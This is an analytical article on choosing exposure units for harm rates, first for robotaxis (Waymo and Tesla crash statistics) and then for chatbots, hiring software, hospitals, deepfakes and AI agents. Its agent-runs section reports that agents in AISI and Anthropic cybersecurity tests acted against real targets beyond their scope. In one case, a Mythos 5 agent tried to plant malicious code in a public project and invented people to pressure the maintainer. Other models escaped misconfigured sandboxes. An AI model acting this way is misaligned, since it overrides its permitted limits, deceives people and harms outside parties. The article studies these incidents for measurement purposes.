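The institute could calculate a rate for Waymo only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which neither the SGO nor any other national rule requires. Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 50 of the 159 reportable crashes, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether those counts are high or low for the miles driven. Mileage is also missing for 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes, because they happened outside driverless operation and Waymo publishes only its rider-only miles.

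In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. In June, the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made a similar request in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that also asked for the number of vehicles and the type of road. The letter quotes NHTSA's warning that its crash data "have not, therefore, been normalized or adjusted by any measure of exposure". According to the senators, the agency regards the SGO as an early warning of defects, not as a way to rank companies. They reply that companies advertise safety statistics that NHTSA has no data to check.

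When a company doesn't publish its miles, outsiders have to estimate them, and the estimates can mislead in either direction. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It put that at about four times the human rate by Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions, and about eight times by a federal benchmark. But if only 22% of the 14 were serious enough to report to the police, as in the institute's sample, Tesla would have had about 3 such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06.

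That calculation probably favors Tesla. The 22% comes from other companies' crashes under an older rule that had a lower threshold for reporting, so a larger share of Tesla's 14 crashes may have been serious. Many of these cars also had an employee on board. By July, according to Electrek, Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 380,000 miles without one. Teoh and colleagues' method can't settle the matter either, because the senators say Tesla routinely withholds the details of its crashes as confidential business information.

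### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes crash figures for the driver-assistance systems in its customers' cars. Hareyan reported in Torque News that the company claimed 6.36 million miles per crash in the third quarter of 2025 for Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways. This was about nine times the US average of 702,000 miles that Tesla used for comparison.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, with a human who must watch the road. In November 2025 Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles of FSD driving in North America, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). It advertised this as seven times fewer than for manually driven vehicles. By February 2026 it had updated its comparison figures, which appear in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats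 After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The table combines the November FSD figure with the February comparison figures.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles | FSD's rate ratio against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.1 million | 0.20 | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
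| US average | 660,000 | 1.52 | 0.13 |

Tesla reports miles per collision, the inverse of a crash rate. This measure makes improvements look larger when crashes are already rare. Going from 5 million to 10 million miles per collision prevents 0.1 collisions per million miles, while going from 700,000 to 1.4 million prevents about 0.7. Waymo prefers crashes per mile for this reason.

The table also shows that the size of the reduction depends on the comparison group. FSD has 87% fewer major collisions than the US average, but 57% fewer than Teslas driven by humans with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla calls its own fleet the most direct comparison because the same sensors and software record both groups, and says the US average only reinforces the result.

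### Testing the US average

Tesla defines crashes differently for its own cars and for the US average. It counts major collisions in its own cars mostly by airbag deployment. For the US average, it counts vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and many of those crashes set off no airbag. If half of the vehicles in the federal tow-away data had been in crashes serious enough to meet the definition Tesla uses for its own cars, the US average would rise from 660,000 to 1.32 million miles per collision, and FSD's advantage would shrink from nearly eight times to about four. The senators' letter points to a federal category for airbag crashes that Tesla could have used. Tesla says the tow-away data are the closest match because the main police-report database consists mostly of minor crashes and the fatality database only of deadly ones. It also notes that many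 crashes go unreported, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Tesla had no national figures to split the US average collision rate by road type, so it applied the difference between highway and non-highway collision rates in its own manually driven cars to the national number. It also estimated the US rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet. These "US average" figures therefore contain no independent evidence about how other Americans' crashes divide between highways and streets, or between minor and major collisions. Tesla says its fleet of more than three million US vehicles represents the country well enough for these estimates.

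Vehicle age favours Tesla too. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, points out that the average US car is more than 12 years old. In the table, manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 61% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas without them. Some of that gap may come from different drivers or roads, but it shows how much collision rates can differ between cars even when people are driving.

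Tesla owners also tend to have higher incomes and newer cars than the average driver, and such drivers usually crash less (Electrek, 2025). The same article reports that Tesla stopped publishing its Autopilot figures for more than a year and edited the earlier ones when it resumed.

### Matching the roads

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several studies of Autopilot, is known for work on normalising crash rates, which means adjusting them for differences in roads or drivers, as Waymo does by district. If people crash a third as often per mile on highways as on the average road, a fair baseline for Autopilot's mostly highway miles would be about 2.1 million miles per crash, and its ninefold advantage would fall to threefold. Correcting for driver age or vehicle age could reduce it further. An exact correction would need the split between road types, which Tesla does not include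 in its quarterly Autopilot figures.

Tesla has now published FSD's results by road type. Its *Article 39* dashboard, prepared to win regulatory approval in Europe, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It shows 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. EVwire reports a 45% reduction on highways. The overall reduction, 57%, falls within this range, so the mix of road types probably explains little of FSD's advantage over other modern Teslas.

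Owners choose when to switch FSD on. They may take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, in which case the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla concedes that its fleet data don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It describes the comparisons as "observational associations", not estimates of what FSD causes. Its executives have been far less cautious in public. According to the senators, Tesla's chief financial officer has called cars using FSD ten times safer than human-driven ones.

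Goodall also doubts the underlying records. He told The Verge that FSD appears to do fairly well on the surface, but that he has little faith in the numbers because of Tesla's "past deceptions".

Tesla's newest claim is that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving across five European countries, according to zecar. The combined distance was 65 million kilometres, or about 40 million miles. Even if FSD had driven all of those miles, it would be expected to have only about 8 major collisions, or about 27 minor ones, at its North American rates, so a few crashes more or less would change the multiple considerably.

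### The human supervisor's share

FSD's collision rate measures the software and its supervising driver together. Suppose the software alone would cause a major collision every 500,000 miles, more often than the average US driver, and the supervising driver prevents nine out of ten. The combined rate would be one every 5 million miles, close to the rate Tesla publishes. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that the software's safety cannot be determined from the published rate alone. Estimating it would require knowing how often drivers take over and what would have happened if they had not.

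Supervision also has drawbacks. IIHS warns that the monotony of monitoring a machine tires drivers' attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much. So the crash rate of driver and software together could be higher than the software's alone on some roads and lower on others.

Tesla agrees that its figures measure FSD and a supervising driver together. It tells European regulators that judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone would mischaracterise its safety, because driver monitoring, education and the driver's ability to take over all contribute. That is a fair defence of the product Tesla sells today, but it also means the figures can't support a claim about cars with nobody at the wheel.

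Some crashes may be left out of FSD's count because the driver takes over before impact. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while the SGO uses a 30-second window. If FSD steers toward a hazard and the driver takes over six seconds before the crash, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD. If it counts the crash as manual driving, it lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual rate, both of which make FSD look safer by comparison. Tesla also relies on the car to transmit its own crash data, and acknowledges on its safety page that poor reception or damaged equipment can prevent this. The senators argue that the gaps may affect the worst crashes most.

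### Which human driver

The average human driver is a lenient standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues treat how people do drive and how well a person could drive as separate questions, both legitimate, but data exist only for the first. Police records can show that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody measures how many miles people drive drunk, so the number of miles driven sober, the denominator for a sober driver's crash rate, is also unknown. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard in its simulations, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver because people move in and out of that state as they drive.

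Simple arithmetic still limits how much this could matter. If impaired and inattentive drivers account for a share c of human crashes and a share m of human miles, everyone else crashes at this fraction of the average rate:

(1 − c) / (1 − m)

If impaired and inattentive drivers cause 30% of crashes and drive 5% of miles, the remaining drivers crash at 0.74 times the average rate. Waymo's crash rate, which is 0.18 times the average driver's, would then be 0.24 times that of the remaining drivers, still a reduction of 76%. For Waymo to be no better than the remaining drivers, the impaired and inattentive ones would have to cause at least 82% of all crashes. With the institute's figure for San Francisco, a much smaller share of 35% to 40% could be enough, depending on how many miles those drivers cover.

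Professional drivers would be a natural comparison for robotaxis, but Waymo says no public source records both crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. It is easier to compare robotaxis with people driving newer cars. In a 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage.

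Comparing crashes per mile can also obscure the extra miles a robotaxi drives empty to its next passenger, which a person driving their own car would not need. In Fortune (2026), David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. At the institute's overall rate ratio of 0.32, robotaxis would have to drive more than about 3.1 miles for every human-driven mile they replace to increase crashes. At its San Francisco ratio of 0.65, the threshold is about 1.5 miles, which is more plausible.

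A crash also puts fewer people at risk of injury when the car is empty. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 25 of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. Waymo replies that it has reduced crashes with airbag deployments by a similar margin, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

### What a single average hides

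In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called Tesla's dashboard "marketing puffery" and wrote that none of its headline claims stands up once a reader has worked through the fine print. The problems with Tesla's baselines are particular to Tesla. But even with better baselines, an average over a whole fleet can look good while one kind of crash, or one version of the software, gets worse.

In the institute's data, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but 19% more crashes with cyclists. The cyclist figure was based on three crashes, and its 95% interval ran from 62% fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's own figures for June 2026, over five times the distance, show 9 cyclist injury crashes where the benchmark predicted 65. The higher cyclist rate in the earlier data was probably noise, which only the additional miles could show.

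Waymo combines all its software releases in one cumulative crash rate, which makes the effect of a single release harder to see. If a faulty update tripled the rate of injury crashes for a week, or about 4 million miles, it would add about five crashes and raise the cumulative rate from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. The company answers that splitting the miles into smaller groups leaves too few crashes for firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using simulation, testing and a written safety case, and treats the crash rate as a check afterwards.

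Teoh and colleagues agree that an automated car is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. Crash rates also leave out hazards that do not result in a crash. In their letter, the senators mention cars that pass stopped school buses, narrowly miss children or block emergency vehicles, and ask NHTSA to make companies report such incidents. Comparing those reports with human driving would require data on how often people do the same things, which databases of police-reported crashes do not contain.

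## Choosing a unit of exposure for AI systems

Miles are the accepted unit of exposure for robotaxis, even though some companies withhold the mileage that outside researchers want. Most other AI systems have no agreed unit. An analyst could measure a chatbot's activity in tokens, messages or users, a hiring program's in decisions, and an autonomous agent's in runs or hours. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms, and the choice can change which of two systems looks safer.

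### Why miles are comparable and messages are not

Any mile on a city street exposes a driver to much the same things, such as other cars, junctions and people crossing. The differences between miles are limited and depend mostly on place and time. Traffic data include both, so an analyst can correct for the differences by reweighting.

Messages to a chatbot vary in risk far more than miles driven do. A request for a synonym offers almost no opportunity for harm, but a question about how much paracetamol a feverish toddler can take could end in a death if one digit of the answer is wrong. The two messages may be equally long and cost the company the same to answer. They differ in their content, which is private, and in the situation of the person typing, which the company often can't see either.

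A rate per message therefore depends heavily on the mix of messages:

harms per message = share of messages that carry a risk × harms per risky message

Suppose people send a chatbot 1 billion messages in a year, 10 million of them about medicines, and bad advice on medicines harms 50 people. The rate is 0.05 harms per million messages. The next year the company adds a coding tool, which brings in another billion messages and no harms. The rate halves to 0.025, although advice on medicines still harms 5 people per million messages on the subject. Robotaxi crash rates can fall in the same way when a company moves cars to quieter suburbs, but in that case the analyst knows where the cars went.

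Analysts can avoid some of this by narrowing the exposure to occasions when the harm could happen. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues use as their unit a conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. Such conversations are much more alike than messages in general, but someone has to identify them, and only the companies that run the chatbots have all the conversations.

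### Tokens, messages and users

Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. The number of tokens measures how much work the model did, and model providers count them carefully because they bill business customers by the token. For models that anyone can download, whoever runs the model has the token counts, and nobody adds them up.

Tokens have a serious defect as a measure of exposure. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) try to build an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile from public data. They warn that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains in performance. If a company replaces a model that uses 500 tokens per answer with one that uses 5,000 and makes the same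 mistakes, its harms per token fall by 90%. Google's token totals are also inflated because the company runs a model on every search query. More efficient models lower the count, and not all providers count tokens the same way.

Messages are closer to what people do with a chatbot, since the system answers each one. The count depends on people's habits, though, because the same five questions can be sent in one message or in five. The company that runs the chatbot holds the data, and the public series of daily ChatGPT messages that Trout and colleagues used has no figure for 2023.

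Some harms also build up over a relationship with a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues mention news reports of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Counting such deaths per message treats each message as a separate chance for something to go wrong, when the length of the exchange may have been part of the danger.

Counting users avoids that problem and follows public health practice, which compares harms with the number of people at risk. It measures how many people use a system but not how much they use it, so someone who asks for one recipe a month counts as much as someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night. Companies hold these figures and publish them for different time periods. The series that Trout and colleagues found counts monthly users for Google's Gemini and weekly users for ChatGPT, so a person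 who opens an app once a month is always included in the Gemini figure but is included in the ChatGPT figure only about one week in four. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, since families share them and some people have several. A count of users leaves out people whom a system can harm even if they don't use it, such as a job applicant or the subject of a fake video.

Estimates of growth in AI use depend on the measures chosen. Trout and colleagues combined user counts, messages, tokens and business spending into one index, which rose about 19-fold between 2023 and 2025. The rise was about 34-fold when ChatGPT's weekly users were left out, and about 15-fold when Gemini's monthly users were left out instead. Any harm rate that uses such an index as its denominator will also depend on which series it includes.

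### One set of harms, opposite rankings

Take two invented chatbots, A and B, over the same year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 100 | 60 |
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Messages | 2 billion | 500 million |
| Messages per user | 200 | 50 |
| Harms per million users | 10 | 6 |
| Harms per million messages | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Per user, A causes 67% more harm than B. Per message, it causes 58% less. The rankings differ because the two rates are linked by how much people use each system:

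harms per user = harms per message × messages per user

A's replies are safer one at a time, but its users receive four times as many of them.

Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different questions. A parent deciding whether a child should have the app for a year wants the rate per user. An engineer checking how often a reply goes wrong wants the rate per message. A regulator might first ask why A's users send so many messages. If they are doing useful work, dividing by messages is fair, just as dividing by miles is fair to a commuter who has to drive a long way. If the company designed A to keep lonely people talking, the extra messages are part of the hazard, and dividing by them makes A look safer the more compulsive it is.

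Counting harms per token can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A uses 200 tokens per message and B, a reasoning model, uses 1,000. A then processes 400 billion tokens and B 500 billion, so A causes 0.25 harms per billion tokens and B causes 0.12. B again appears safer, because it uses more tokens for each answer. A company that can choose its own unit can advertise whichever comparison favors it.

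### Tasks and decisions

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as a drafted letter or a settled insurance claim. It is the natural unit for comparing a system with people, because employers already think of human work in tasks. But tasks have no standard size. Fixing a spelling mistake on a web page and rewriting a payment system each count as one coding task. The typical size also changes. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, so an average agent task this year may be several times as long as last year's and leave more room for error. It is also unclear who could count the tasks. The provider sees the messages and the customer knows what they were for, but often neither records where one task stopped and the next began. If they record only finished tasks, the denominator leaves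 out the abandoned ones.

Decisions are easier to define. A decision is the point where a system's output changes what happens to somebody, for example when a bank refuses a loan. The organisation that uses the system holds the data, if it keeps any. The difficulty is deciding how closely an output must be tied to an outcome before it counts, which matters a great deal in healthcare.

Santoro sets out three possible units for hospitals. The finest is the model output, meaning every risk score, prediction or alert the software generates, whether or not a clinician looks at it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of these, mostly in the background, and current record systems cannot trace a patient's outcome back to any one of them. The middle unit is the AI-assisted decision, a documented case in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these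 if their electronic records flagged them, but most do not yet. The broadest unit is the patient encounter in which any AI system is active. Hospitals can estimate it from existing data, but it counts a visit where software sorted the appointment list the same as one where software suggested the diagnosis.

Suppose 6 patients come to harm in a hospital's 1,000 encounters involving AI, which include 3,000 assisted decisions and 200,000 model outputs. That is 6 harms per 1,000 encounters, 2 per 1,000 decisions or 0.03 per 1,000 outputs. If the hospital sets its software to recalculate every risk score each hour instead of every four hours, the number of outputs quadruples and the rate per output falls by three-quarters, even though the patients are no safer.

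The decision looks like the best of these units for most purposes. It is the point at which the software can affect care, and the obstacle to counting decisions is poor record-keeping, which hospitals can fix. This unit misses cases in which the software should have raised an alarm but didn't, because without a recommendation there is no assisted decision to count. The encounter is the better denominator for those failures.

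Santoro argues that each unit also implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output suggests the model's developer is responsible, a rate per decision includes the clinician, and a rate per encounter includes the hospital that installed the system. He also wants every denominator split by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. In the invented hospital, if 2,400 of the decisions concerned insured patients and 600 uninsured ones, with 3 harms in each group, the overall rate would be 2 per 1,000, but the rate would be 1.25 for the insured and 5 for the uninsured. US health rules require disclosures about training data and the management of bias, but these do not provide such rates. The health department has proposed removing some of the disclosures.

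Employers need not disclose automated hiring decisions. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report that more than 90% of employers with applicant-tracking systems use them for first-cut decisions. Even a vendor willing to publish its volumes would have to decide what to count. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the vendor could count one ranking, 500 assessments, or 480 unrecorded rejections. The vendor has the scores and the employer knows whom it hired, but the applicants, who bear any harm, see neither. Lawsuits such as those against the hiring-software company Workday reveal only individual complaints.

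### Deepfakes and deliberate misuse

For deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made with AI), Santoro suggests three possible denominators: the number of synthetic files, the number of people exposed to them, or the number of contexts in which a deepfake could do harm, such as fraud or an election. Counting files gives a holiday photo with a new background the same weight as a forged speech by a candidate. Counting viewers suits the forged speech, because its effect grows with its audience, but a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl can do grave damage after only ten classmates have seen it. Counting contexts fits the harm best, but nobody has a way to list them.

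The data are scattered too. A company that runs an image generator knows how many files it made, and a social network knows how many people saw a post, but neither can follow a file from creation to harm. People can also make deepfakes with downloaded models, which don't send usage data to anyone.

Misuse is harder to measure than accidents because the people who create the exposure try to hide it, whereas drivers do not disguise their miles. A fraudster who wants a message that looks like it came from a bank may say it is for staff training, and a hacker may split a malicious program into parts that each look innocent. A security researcher may make exactly the same request for a legitimate purpose. Anyone counting misuse therefore has to infer intent, and will do so best for attackers who hide it badly.

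Successful attacks are the most likely to go unrecorded, which lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the success rate. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to get scam scripts from a chatbot. Its filters stop 600 and the other 400 succeed, but the company learns of only 10 successes. It therefore records 10 successes in 610 attempts, a rate of 1.6%, when the true rate is 40%. If better investigators trace 50 successes the next year, with the same attackers and filters, the recorded rate rises to 7.7% and the chatbot appears almost five times as easy to abuse.

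The misuse figures that companies publish have this flaw. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish figures such as counts of banned accounts and of material passed to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. Trout and colleagues point out that a company finds more violations when it spends more looking for them, and that the totals mix harms that happened with harms the company prevented.

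An analyst can also use the number of potential victims as the unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people face fraud by AI-cloned voices by combining census data on age with surveys of who has encountered such scams. Potential victims have no reason to hide, so their number can at least be measured. A rate based on it would show how dangerous the scams are to the public, but not how often a given model refuses to help with one.

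### Agent runs and agent hours

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human supervision. A run is one attempt at one goal, from the starting instruction until the agent stops. Developers and their customers can count runs from their logs, and testers routinely do, so most published failure rates for agents are per run.

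In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one such count in its *Incident Report*. The report covers 122 runs of seven models on cybersecurity challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

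Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected runs for Mythos 5, and the rest of the breakdown follows from that number.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

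The overall rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) depends mostly on how many of the runs AISI gave to Mythos 5. Mythos 5's rate is also uncertain. If the runs were independent, 9 in 43 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 36%. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI also counted 19 separate actions in the 10 runs, but most were part of one agent's sustained effort, so dividing 19 by 122 would overstate how often agents start acting this way.

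Runs also differ in length. A coding assistant may finish in two minutes, whereas the runs in a set of incidents that Anthropic investigated took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. If an agent does something harmful at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of at least one such event in a run of t hours is

1 − e^(−rt)

If r is 0.01 per hour, a 10-hour run has a 9.5% chance of at least one incident and a 34-hour run has a 29% chance. The agent looks about three times as dangerous on the longer job if risk is measured per run, even though its hourly rate is the same.

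Agent hours therefore measure exposure for agents partly as miles do for cars, but with their own distortions. An agent on faster hardware fits more actions into an hour, and one waiting for a program to finish builds up hours without doing anything. The risk per hour also varies. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" problem-solving, and a faulty prompt had led some of its agents to believe that their task had no legitimate solution. An hour spent stuck is probably more dangerous than an hour of progress. A count of actions with outside effects, such as messages sent or files changed on someone else's system, might track the opportunity for harm more closely than either runs or hours, and the logs already record these actions.

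### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

AISI designed its test to find out the worst the models could do. It gave the agents open internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, and nobody watched the runs live. It did not tell the agents to stay off real systems. Customers do not get the models in that form, and few ask an agent to break into a network. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

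Anthropic's tests show how much the rate depends on the setting. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, all of them runs in which the model could have reached the internet. That is one run in 23,501, compared with one in 12 at AISI. Part of the gap is in the numerators, since Anthropic counted break-ins and AISI counted any out-of-scope action against real targets. The denominators differ more, because most of Anthropic's runs may have offered little or no opportunity for this harm. Anthropic had meant its test environments to be sealed, and the models got out only where a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

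In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, in runs that the first review had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others of similar severity. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is a rate of one in 69 million. The number of harmful runs had risen by one, while the denominator had grown more than 3,000-fold. The search was a sensible way to look for more incidents, but its total would be a poor denominator for a harm rate because it included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as the logs of subsidiary agents.

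The same follow-up reports rates for individual models in a simulation of one incident, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The comparison is useful because all three models faced the same conditions. But the 80% applies to Mythos 5 in that simulation, just as the 21% applies to it in AISI's challenge, and neither is its rate in an office.

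One objection to using rates from tests is that an agent may misbehave only because it thinks its surroundings are simulated. The evidence on this is mixed. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), Mythos 5 attacked just as often after AISI researchers edited its notes to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Anthropic re-ran the most serious of its own incidents and found that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So agents might well behave this way outside a test, at least on hacking tasks, but neither study shows how often.

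Turning test results into a rate in use would take the method that Waymo applies to city districts:

rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of real runs in the situation × failure rate in the situation)

A test supplies the failure rate for one situation. The share of real runs that resemble that situation is exposure data, and it can affect the estimate more than anything else. If customers start 1 billion agent runs in a year and one in 10 million resembles AISI's test, about 8 runs would go wrong at AISI's overall rate. If one in 100,000 resembles it, about 820 would. The true share could lie outside that range, and the total would still leave out situations that no tester has thought of. Anthropic describes building tests that represent how a system behaves once people are using it as an open research problem.

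Even AISI's next results may not be comparable with its last results. Open internet access was standard in its hacking tests in July but no longer is, so a lower figure next year could be due to the restricted access.

### What companies publish and what the law requires

Public figures on AI use come mostly from company announcements, which the research group Epoch AI and others collect. These figures are totals for a whole product and are not broken down by what people were doing. Trout and colleagues could pair harm and usage figures from the same company only once. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold, while ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold. This suggests that actions and reports per message fell slightly, though the moderation count depends on how hard the company looked.

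Laws that require reports of AI incidents are new and narrow. The table combines the May 2026 summary by Mengesha and colleagues with the dates now in force.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | August 2025 |
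| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone uses such as hiring software now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Santoro, writing in April, had expected incident reporting to start in August 2026. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so companies will probably have little to report under it before the new dates. The delay covers hiring and healthcare,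 where Santoro finds the denominator hardest to define.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident triggers each of these reporting duties, and none of them includes a count of the users, decisions or runs among which the incident occurred. The incident counts will also be incomplete. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that an ordinary reader would call serious, and no one has a mandate to combine or publish the reports that reach different EU authorities. Neither American law requires the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting mandate anywhere else, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts a 2023 Chinese rule that requires companies to report illegal content to the government.

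The EU's monitoring rules come closer to requiring exposure data. Article 72 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on them after release, and a code of practice contains a similar provision for the largest general-purpose models. A provider could meet that duty by logging decisions and their outcomes, but it does not have to, because neither text specifies a method of analysis.

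California requires companies testing autonomous cars to report both crashes and miles driven. SB 53, however, is like the federal crash order: it requires incident reports but no measure of exposure.

Part of the reason may be that lawmakers borrow from older industries. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine of them, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power, and identified seven design choices, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether near misses count. None of the seven concerns measuring the amount of activity, which is needed to turn reports into a rate. Those industries hardly need their reporting schemes to measure it. Airlines and airports count flights anyway, and one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Nobody keeps an equivalent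 record of AI decisions or agent runs, so an AI reporting scheme copied from aviation could count incidents but not calculate how often they occur per decision or run.

Insurers may obtain usage data before regulators do, since they cannot price a policy without knowing roughly how much the customer uses the system. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model providers to track each policyholder's use, much as some car insurers monitor driving, and that they pool their incident records in a shared database. Unless insurers also pool the usage figures, in an agreed unit, that database will lack an exposure denominator, as the public ones do.

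## Counting harms that are diffuse, informational or delayed

A perfect log of every AI decision would supply only the denominator of a harm rate. Someone would still have to count the harmful events. Road crashes are unusually easy to count because each one happens at one moment in one place, leaves dents or injuries, and is usually noticed straight away by the people involved. Many harms from AI lack some or all of these features. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot doesn't notice it happening. A job applicant whom a biased program ranks 40th instead of 15th gets the same rejection email as the other rejected applicants. A doctor who has come to rely on software may not notice a loss of skill until the software fails.

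### How cases reach the databases

When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across, while a few use keyword alerts or translation tools to search for cases. Besides news articles, contributors send some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

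A small number of people shape what the database contains. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of reports per incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor measure of how much attention a case received. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that the interests of a few editors partly explain the prominence of police cases.

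A commercial news platform supplies the OECD monitor with clusters of articles about AI events of any kind, and the monitor's language models sort them. This catches more than volunteers do, but it also includes what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, such as a feature about a trend or an article about a weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

Both catalogues reflect what journalists choose to cover. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case is most likely to be included if the harm is sudden, dramatic, clearly the fault of AI and suffered by an English speaker with the means to complain. A chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral fits that description. Bias that comes to light through a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being included. They give the lowest chance to a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single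 borrower can afford to pursue the case, no reporter hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

This bias also affects trends. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. Misinformation may have become rarer, or journalists may have stopped treating it as news; the counts are consistent with either. Simon Mylius, who built the classification tool behind those figures, told Booth that disinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any one incident but add up to significant harm.

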